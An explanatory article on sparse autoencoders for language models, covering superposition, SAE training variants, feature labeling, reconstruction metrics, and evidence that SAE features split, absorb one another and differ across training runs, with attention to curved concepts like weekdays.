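# Sparse autoencoders for language models, and whether they shatter curved concepts

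## Activations, directions and curved shapes: the background

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from the inside how a trained network arrives at its output. An SAE rewrites the larger network's numbers as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, called the dictionary. People read these entries as concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a security hole in a piece of code. Each entry is a direction, a straight line along which something can be more or less present. Some concepts, such as the months or the colour wheel, do not obviously fit on a straight line. In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire wrote in *The World Inside Neural Networks* that SAEs tend to "shatter" curved arrangements into many small,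 apparently unrelated pieces.

### What a model holds for one token

A transformer, the usual kind of network behind a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each. It then sends these lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. One can picture it as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

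The main vector of this kind is the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. The update fits on one line, as in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026):

h(after layer ℓ) = h(after layer ℓ − 1) + attention term + feed-forward term

The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward term comes from a block of simple units, called neurons, that processes each token separately. Each layer only adds to the total, so it can remove an earlier addition only by adding its negative. After layer 20, the vector is the original lookup plus forty additions, and later layers can access the results of the first twenty only through these sums. Elhage and colleagues point out that one feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons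 that have already added their results outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

There is no reason to expect the individual numbers in the residual stream to be meaningful on their own. If someone rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave the same, but every coordinate would hold something different. The neurons of a feed-forward block are more promising, because each applies a nonlinear function to its own number (in the simplest case the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged), and this makes the axes less arbitrary. Even so, many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that fires for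 the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### Concepts as directions

If single coordinates do not carry the concepts, combinations of them might. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept is a direction in the space of activations, and its strength is the length along that direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who made the term popular, wrote the activation vector as a sum

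x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

where w₁ is the direction of the first concept, x₁ says how strongly that concept is present, and so on. The old motivating example comes from word vectors: king minus man plus woman lands near queen, as if "female" were a fixed step that one could take from anywhere. (It is often less neat than that. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recall that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.)

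Some researchers use a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the concepts a network uses are directions, and others a weak version, that at least some are. The counterexamples that Lee and colleagues collect seem to refute the strong version. For instance, days of the week and months are arranged in circles in two language models. The weak version is very hard to refute, and most papers rely on it in practice, often to justify using linear tools rather than as a claim to test.

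By itself, though, failing to find a direction is weak evidence that a representation isn't linear. The survey describes a small model trained on the moves of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Researchers fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations, to tell black discs from white, and the probes were right only 62 to 75% of the time. The same kind of probe reached 99% when fitted to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's. The model had a direction for whose disc it was, rather than for the disc's color. Something that looks curved might likewise turn out to be straight under another description, and anyone who claims a concept is curved has to consider that possibility.

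### Three concepts in two dimensions

An n-dimensional space has at most n directions at right angles to one another. A model can represent more than n concepts by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, so reading off one concept also picks up a little of the others.

The smallest interesting case fits in a plane. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, place three directions of length 1 at 120° to each other:

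w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

We read a concept back by multiplying the stored vector by that concept's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products. The sum is 1 when a direction is multiplied by itself this way, and −0.5 when it is multiplied by either of the others. We then set negative readings to zero, as a ReLU does.

| Concepts present | Stored vector | Three raw readings | After zeroing negatives |
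|---|---|---|---|
| first, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| first and second, both at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| first at 2, second at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| all three, at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is present, the readout recovers its strength exactly. When two are present at equal strength, it returns half the strength of each, and in the third row it returns zero for the weaker one. A search could still recover the weaker concept in principle, because if at most two concepts are present, only one combination of positive strengths fits the stored vector. In the last row, three equal concepts cancel to the same vector as no concepts at all, so no method can distinguish the two cases. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most concepts are absent on any given input.

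A high-dimensional space can hold more directions than dimensions with much less overlap than a plane can. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))). This lower bound is 0.5 for three directions in two dimensions, as above, but only about 0.015 for 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions. The largest overlap in a real arrangement may be higher, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension.

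In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would represent more concepts than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

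Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since with more concepts than neurons each neuron has to take part in several directions. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neuron axes, so that both neurons respond to both concepts even though the concepts don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which so few neurons could fire at once that superposition was impossible, and the neurons still mixed concepts. They explain this with a calculation for a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each followed by a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one concept and about 0.7 if it fires for two, which splits the four into pairs, so training on next-token prediction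 favors a neuron that responds to two concepts.

### Learning the directions from sparsity

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a great many, someone still has to find the directions. Neuroscientists had a method for a very similar problem well before language models. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to know why cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to edges in particular places and at particular angles. They wrote a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basis patterns, and had a program learn the patterns by making this total as small as possible:

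squared reconstruction error + λ × cost of the weights

The penalty term encourages sparsity. One version they tried adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. Two weights of about 0.71 then give a penalty of 1.41, while a single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1, although the two sets of weights have the same length as vectors. The penalty therefore favors using few patterns, and the constant λ sets how much reconstruction error is allowed in exchange. Learning alternates between two steps. With the patterns fixed, the program finds the weights for each patch that minimize the error and penalty together. It then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches.

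Olshausen and Field ran this on ten photographs of natural scenes from the American northwest, cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches, with 192 patterns to learn. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all the patterns were small edge detectors, each confined to one spot, one angle and one scale, much like the cells. The function being minimized has no term for edges, so they came from the statistics of the photographs and the sparsity requirement. Principal component analysis, the standard way to find the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gave patterns spread across the whole patch, most of which resembled no known cell.

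The method also allows an overcomplete code, which has more elements than the input has effective dimensions (Olshausen and Field, 1997, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*). Superposition requires such a code. Many different sets of weights can then reproduce the same input equally well, and the sparsity penalty determines which set is used.

The edge result is relevant to curved concepts because the angle of a line varies continuously, and after half a turn the line is back where it began. The program learned separate patterns, each for a narrow range of angles, rather than learning angle as a single quantity. An observer who looked at only one of these patterns could not tell that others covered neighbouring angles.

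### Manifolds

A manifold is a shape that looks flat up close, the way a curve looks like a straight line and the Earth's surface looks like a plane. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. Its embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the whole shape.

A circle is one-dimensional, since one angle fixes a position on it, but the smallest flat space that contains it is a plane, which has two dimensions. The surface of a sphere is two-dimensional and needs a three-dimensional space to contain it. A helix, the shape of a corkscrew, is one-dimensional, since distance along the curve fixes a position, but in its coiled shape it needs three dimensions because no plane contains it. These numbers stay the same when the surrounding space is much bigger, so a circle among activation vectors with 4,096 entries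 still lies in a plane.

Because the two numbers differ, a single direction may not be enough to tell the points of a curved concept apart. Suppose the seven weekdays are equally spaced around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62 on the first axis and differ only on the second, where Tuesday is at 0.78 and Sunday at −0.78. Rotating the axis doesn't solve this in general, because the position along any one direction is the same at two points on an unbroken circle, except at the maximum and minimum.

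Chris Olah, in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), separated two claims that the 2022 definition of the linear representation hypothesis had combined. The first is that concepts are one-dimensional. The second, which Olah thought was deeper, is that concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circle violates the first claim but can still satisfy the second. In that case, each point on the circle defines its own ray from the origin, so the weekday circle is a continuous family of directions, none of which represents weekdays better than its neighbours. A finite dictionary can include only some of these directions, or a pair of axes for the plane.

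*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general model in which an activation vector is a sum of a few points, each from a different manifold. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the ordinary hypothesis. The counterpart of superposition occurs when the embedding dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than the dimension of the activation space.

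Interpretability researchers use the word "manifold" more loosely than mathematicians do. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, calling their usage "partly convention" and "partly hope". In practice, they have a finite set of activation vectors that appears to lie on a curved, low-dimensional shape. They assume the strict definition in their proofs but leave open whether real activations satisfy it. The looser usage matters most for concepts with few values. Seven clusters of weekday vectors in a ring could lie on a circle, or they could be seven separate directions that happen to share a plane. Olah suggested checking intermediate values. If a model's vector for "midnight on Tuesday" fell between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be evidence for a real curve.

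Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* says that interpretability researchers at first hoped each direction an SAE learned would represent a single concept, and that the length along it would be something like that concept's intensity. That hope raises the questions of what an SAE does to an activation vector and what it does to a concept whose vectors lie on a curve.

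## How a sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features

Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best weights separately for each patch of a photograph. A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with one fixed calculation, the encoder, which turns an activation vector into a list of feature activations. A second calculation, the decoder, turns the list back into a vector of the original size. Training adjusts both so that the output is close to the input while only a few features are active.

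Bricken and colleagues had two reasons for choosing an encoder over a search. It is cheap enough to run on billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a good search might be too strong, and dig out features that the language model itself has no means of reading. An encoder has much the same build as one of the model's feed-forward blocks, so whatever it can pick out, the model can plausibly pick out too. (Plausibly is the right word. Shi and colleagues note that researchers who repeated the argument in 2024 left it untested.)

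### Encoder, decoder and loss

In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes

f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

Here h is the activation vector, with n numbers, and b is a learned offset of the same size. W is a matrix with one row for each of the m features, so multiplying by it gives m scores. The list c adds a learned constant to each score, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero. The outcome, f, is the sparse code: m feature activations, most of them zero. The decoder then computes the reconstruction

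ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where d₁ is the direction of the first feature, f₁ its activation, and so on. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activation vectors:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The loss has the same form as Olshausen and Field's, a squared error plus a weighted penalty, here called the L1 penalty. Training also keeps every direction at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty without changing its reconstruction, by halving all its activations and doubling the length of all its directions.

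### Five features in three dimensions

Take activation vectors with three numbers and a dictionary of five directions:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1), d₄ = (−0.6, −0.8, 0), d₅ = (0, −0.6, −0.8)

To keep the arithmetic short, let b be zero, every entry of c be −0.3, and the rows of W be the same five directions. (Training often starts with the two sets matching, but they can diverge afterwards.) We will encode the vector h = (2, 0.2, 1).

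Taking the dot product of h with each direction gives the scores 2, 0.2, 1, −1.36 and −0.92. Adding −0.3 to each gives 1.7, −0.1, 0.7, −1.66 and −1.22, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving the code (1.7, 0, 0.7, 0, 0) with two of the five features active. The decoder adds 1.7d₁ and 0.7d₃ to get (1.7, 0, 0.7), which differs from h by (0.3, 0.2, 0.3), a squared error of 0.22.

If λ is 0.6, the penalty is 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44 and the total loss is 1.66. Without the −0.3, the code would have been (2, 0.2, 1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction perfect, but the penalty alone would have been 1.92, so the worse reconstruction has the lower loss. Part of the reduction comes from removing the weak second feature, which is the penalty's purpose. The rest comes from setting d₁ and d₃ to 1.7 and 0.7 when their true strengths are 2 and 1. Researchers call this shrinkage, and it is systematic. For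 a feature of true strength a that overlaps with no other active feature, (a − f)² + λf is smallest at f = a − λ/2, so each such feature comes out too low by the same amount.

### Other ways to keep the code sparse

The L1 penalty shrinks the strengths of active features because the same number determines both whether a feature is active and how strongly. The Gated SAE, an early fix, computes the two separately and penalizes only the first. Shi and colleagues report that it often needs about half as many active features for the same accuracy, with only a small part of the gain coming from removing this shrinkage and most from better directions.

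Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the sparsity penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest scores and zeroes the rest, so the loss contains only the reconstruction error. The researcher sets the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. The choice of k still matters a great deal. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, cite a synthetic test with 128 known features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 and 23.4% with k = 50.

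A fixed budget also suits some inputs better than others. Suppose the five-feature dictionary encodes another vector, g = (−0.9, −1.2, 0), which is exactly 1.5 times d₄. Because d₄ and d₅ overlap, d₅ also gets a score of 0.72, all of it interference. The code for g should therefore use only d₄, but h needs a budget of two to keep d₃, and that budget would add d₅ to the code for g.

For a batch of n vectors, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest scores across the batch, so some vectors get more features than others. A feature's activation then depends on which other texts are in the batch. To avoid this, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) replaces the batch-wide selection after training with a fixed threshold, the average of the smallest score kept in each batch.

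JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature during training. A score above the threshold passes through at full size, and anything below it becomes zero. The penalty is λ times the number of active features, whatever their strength, so making an active feature weaker doesn't lower the penalty. A small change to a threshold usually leaves this count unchanged, so the slope that would normally guide training is zero almost everywhere. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gets around this with straight-through estimators, which use an approximate slope instead.

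The table applies these rules to h and g. Only the ReLU row uses the −0.3.

| Rule | Code for h | Squared error | Code for g | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, constants of −0.3 | (1.7, 0, 0.7, 0, 0) | 0.22 | (0, 0, 0, 1.2, 0.42) | 0.15 |
| TopK, k = 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.04 | (0, 0, 0, 1.5, 0) | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (2, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.04 | (0, 0, 0, 1.5, 0.72) | 0.52 |
| BatchTopK, three features for the pair | (2, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.04 | (0, 0, 0, 1.5, 0) | 0 |
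| JumpReLU, thresholds of 0.8 | (2, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.04 | (0, 0, 0, 1.5, 0) | 0 |

On Google's Gemma 2 2B model, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at every budget tested, but it disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at k = 16. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that one large set of JumpReLU SAEs still shrank activations, with reconstructions about 10% shorter than the original vectors.

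A separate problem is that some features stop firing early in training. A feature that never fires gets no correction from the loss, so it stays dead. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these features to match activation vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died if they did nothing to prevent it. They started the encoder as a copy of the decoder's directions, as in the worked example, and added a small extra loss that trains the dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss.

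Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, are designed for features that form a hierarchy. Suppose one feature fires for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". An SAE can use one active feature for "snake" instead of two if the snake feature's direction includes a bit of "begins with S". The general feature can then stop firing on "snake", which makes its label slightly wrong. Researchers call this absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a remedy in which the dictionary has nested sections, such as the first 2,000 features and the first 8,000, and each section has to reconstruct the input without help from later features. A specific feature in a later section then cannot stand in for a general feature in the first.

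In similar first-letter tests on Gemma 2 2B, the change cut a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by two percentage points. But in board-game models, where researchers knew the true features, Shi and colleagues report no difference between Matryoshka and the other designs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that the nesting doesn't guarantee that two training runs end up with the same features.

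### From 512 features to 34 million

In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. at Anthropic independently applied SAEs to language models. Bricken et al. used a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096 features.

The dictionaries grew very fast after that. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, but only about 12 million of these were alive. The same year Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They took steps to prevent dead features, and only 7% died, leaving roughly 15 million alive, more than in the larger dictionary.

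Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so it doesn't measure how many concepts a model has. As dictionaries grow, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, and many features in a large dictionary probably overlap. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction improves predictably with dictionary size, and that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

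Training at this scale is expensive, so most outside researchers work with SAEs that companies have released. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) published more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Llama Scope, also from 2024, covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 on December 19, 2025, and Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation now presents it as the current version. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) combines JumpReLU with a training penalty for straying from a target number of active features. The newest large collection is *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), from May 2026.

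| Collection | Language models | Features per SAE | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | about 32,000 or 131,000 | 50 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 262,000 at every layer, up to 1 million at four | about 10 to 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35 billion parameters | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |

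For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Qwen-Scope turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into a list of about 64,000, of which at most 50 or 100 are nonzero. Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, while Gemma Scope 2 also has SAEs for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. Gemma Scope 2 uses a form of Matryoshka training, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which recommends the 262,000-feature SAEs with 30 to 60 active features for most purposes. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe another set of SAEs, for chat-tuned Qwen3 models. In June 2026 they promised to release the weights within months.

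The groups that built the largest SAEs no longer work mainly on them. The Gemma Scope 2 announcement mentions that the team has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, from the long-term aim of decomposing whole models into interpretable parts to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

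### How features get their labels

After training, an SAE's features have numbers but no names. The usual way to name a feature is to run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and look for what they share. For example, Google DeepMind's release post shows a feature labeled "Online scams and fraudulent emails" that fires on "discounted", "Nigerian Prince", "defrauding" and "spot a scam".

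Nobody can label a million features by hand, so researchers give a language model the passages that activate each feature most strongly and ask for a short description, which they can then test. Engels and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write a description from the top examples, then use only that description to predict whether the feature would fire on new passages. They tested each feature on seven passages from each tenth of its activation range, plus 50 that did not activate it. Including weak activations matters because a feature that is clearly about scams when strongly active may be about something vaguer when weakly active.

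One can also start from a concept and look for the features that correspond to it. The Qwen Team describes comparing two sets of texts, for example with and without a certain style, and picking the features whose average activation differs most between them.

An explanation of a feature can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well because it covered every case where the feature fired, and the scoring method subtracted little for other uses of the word. They expected this problem to get worse as features become rarer and more specific. Lamsiyah and colleagues call a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected top examples, and better supported if it predicts the feature's activity on unseen text. Their strongest grade requires hard negative examples and a description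 that separates the feature from similar ones. They also cite a comparison in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights got overall interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models in several settings, which is a reason not to rely on such scores alone.

The last requirement, telling a feature apart from similar ones, is probably the most important for curved concepts. The usual procedure labels one feature at a time from its own passages, so it can miss the feature's neighbours, as with the edge patterns.

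### How good is a reconstruction?

The simplest measure of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained. This is the SAE's average squared error divided by that of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation vector. A value of 0.2 means that the SAE explains 80% of the variance.

The fraction of variance explained can make an SAE look much better than it is. In many language models, a few tokens, often the first in the text, have extremely large values in a few coordinates, so most of the variance lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026) analyzed this effect in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. If a share w of the variance lies along that direction and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, the reported unexplained fraction is the unexplained fraction of everything else multiplied by 1 − w. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96%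 of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, about 890 times the reported unexplained fraction.

The distortion depends on the model and on how the SAE's makers prepared the data. For Gemma Scope 2, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was only about twice the reported one. The Qwen Team filtered out activation vectors of extreme length before training. Skipping the first token cuts the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

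The other common measure is how much worse the language model's next-token predictions get when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation vector at one layer and the later layers run on it. Delisle and Tan call the increase in loss the splice cost. It catches small reconstruction errors that affect the model's predictions, and it can give a different result from the first measure. When He and colleagues doubled the number of active features from 80 to 160, the explained variance hardly changed, but the spliced model's predictions generally improved.

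How good an SAE looks also depends on the comparison. A popular choice compares the model with the SAE spliced in to the same model with all the activations at that layer set to zero. Zeroing them damages the predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. By that standard, Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. They preferred to report that GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

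Some researchers train SAEs directly on the model's predictions, because squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, even if later layers barely use it. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that used 593 features for a cluster around a single high-variance direction, which had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained partly to preserve the model's output used two features for the same cluster.

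Even perfect reconstruction would not prove much about the features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation using only one feature at a time, by having a direction for every possible vector. They call such a dictionary "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Gao and colleagues found that the error falls as dictionaries grow, but the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. Engels and colleagues called the part of the activations that SAEs leave unexplained "dark matter" and studied it in SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

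For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features, a fitted curve predicts that an SAE with 16,000 features leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, and one with a million leaves about 22%. If the trend continues, the unexplained share levels off at about 19% as SAEs grow. Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The error was surprisingly predictable. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the original activation vector to the error vector, and it typically predicted about half of the error (between 15% and 72%, depending on the SAE). They read this as a sign that there are whole groups of directions the SAE mostly fails to learn. The rest of the error, which they call nonlinear error, stayed at roughly 12% of the total variance at that layer of Gemma 2 9B regardless of dictionary size, so larger SAEs improved only by reducing the linearly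 predictable error.

Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on the nonlinear error to test whether that error is just more features that a bigger dictionary would capture. The new SAE left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable by automated scoring. The difference is modest, but like the flat 12%, it suggests that the nonlinear error is not just more features. The nonlinear error also damages the model's predictions about as much as expected from its size.

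Engels and colleagues also tested whether the encoder caused the error by replacing it with a search that picks each vector's active features one at a time from the same dictionary. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. The encoder, the shortcut that separates an SAE from Olshausen and Field's method, therefore explains little of the nonlinear part. Gao and colleagues had suggested that unstructured noise might cause the error floor. Engels and colleagues suggest that some of the error may also consist of nonlinear functions of the model's features, which SAEs of any size might never learn.

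## Whether the features are the model's own units

Part of the appeal of SAEs was the hope that their features are the units the model itself computes with. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* described features as "fundamental building blocks" of a model's decision-making. On this view, an activation vector is a combination of simple parts, and a good enough SAE identifies them all.

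In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a list of the model's own units would have to be unique, complete, and atomic, meaning that no entry breaks down into others. They call such units canonical. SAE features can be useful without being canonical, but if they aren't canonical, an odd-looking dictionary may reflect the SAE's settings more than the model.

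### Splitting and blending

In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger SAE replace one feature in a smaller SAE. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, three features replaced it, one for base64's letters, one for its digits and one for stretches that encode plain text.

That would be harmless if larger dictionaries only drew finer distinctions, but they can also contain features that smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues showed this by "stitching", or inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A new feature improves the reconstruction, while one that repeats what the smaller SAE already has makes it worse, because the same information is counted twice. They compared the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right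 angles. When they moved features from a 1,536-feature SAE for GPT-2 into a 768-feature one, those with a similarity below 0.7 to every existing feature tended to improve the reconstruction.

Some features of the larger SAEs each resembled several features of the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of colored shapes. An SAE can represent three colors and three shapes with six features, two of which are active on each input. If it instead uses nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty therefore favors the nine, although they add no information.

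One way to look for features that blend several concepts is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. In one experiment, a meta-SAE split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This is good evidence that the Einstein feature isn't atomic. But the meta-SAE's features also depend on the size chosen for it, so "scientist" may not be atomic either.

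### General features with gaps

Absorption, which Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent, is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes feature 6510 of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 features. The feature appears to fire on words that begin with S, and as a detector of those words it has an F1 score of 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. But it does not fire on "short", where the active feature is 1085, which fires on variants of that word.

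Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

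As with the "snake" feature, the L1 penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can reduce the penalty this way every time the word occurs.

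Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause of absorption with four artificial concepts. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside a second, broader one, the broader concept's feature stopped firing whenever the narrower concept was present. Both datasets fit the linear representation hypothesis perfectly, so the hierarchy alone was enough to cause absorption. They then found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

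Ordinary splitting is less of a problem, because anyone who finds the separate features can combine them. In another Gemma Scope SAE, for example, one feature fires on words starting with a lowercase L and another on words starting with a capital L. The gap in feature 6510 is harder to notice, because its strongest examples don't show that "short" is missing.

### Different runs, different features

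If there were a unique list of features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find it even from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of such SAEs one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of about 45° between matched vectors, so the test isn't especially strict. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

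Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The best available match in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. With nine runs instead of two, about 35% of a run's features still appeared in no other run. Older SAEs with an L1 penalty shared a larger fraction of their features across runs than TopK SAEs did, and larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction than small ones.

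*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, and found that more features matched as the samples grew. With BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, 2.2% of features had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, 16.9% after 25 million and 28.9% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

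Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. If they did, these mismatches come only from the difference in the amount of data and don't include any effect of different starting weights.

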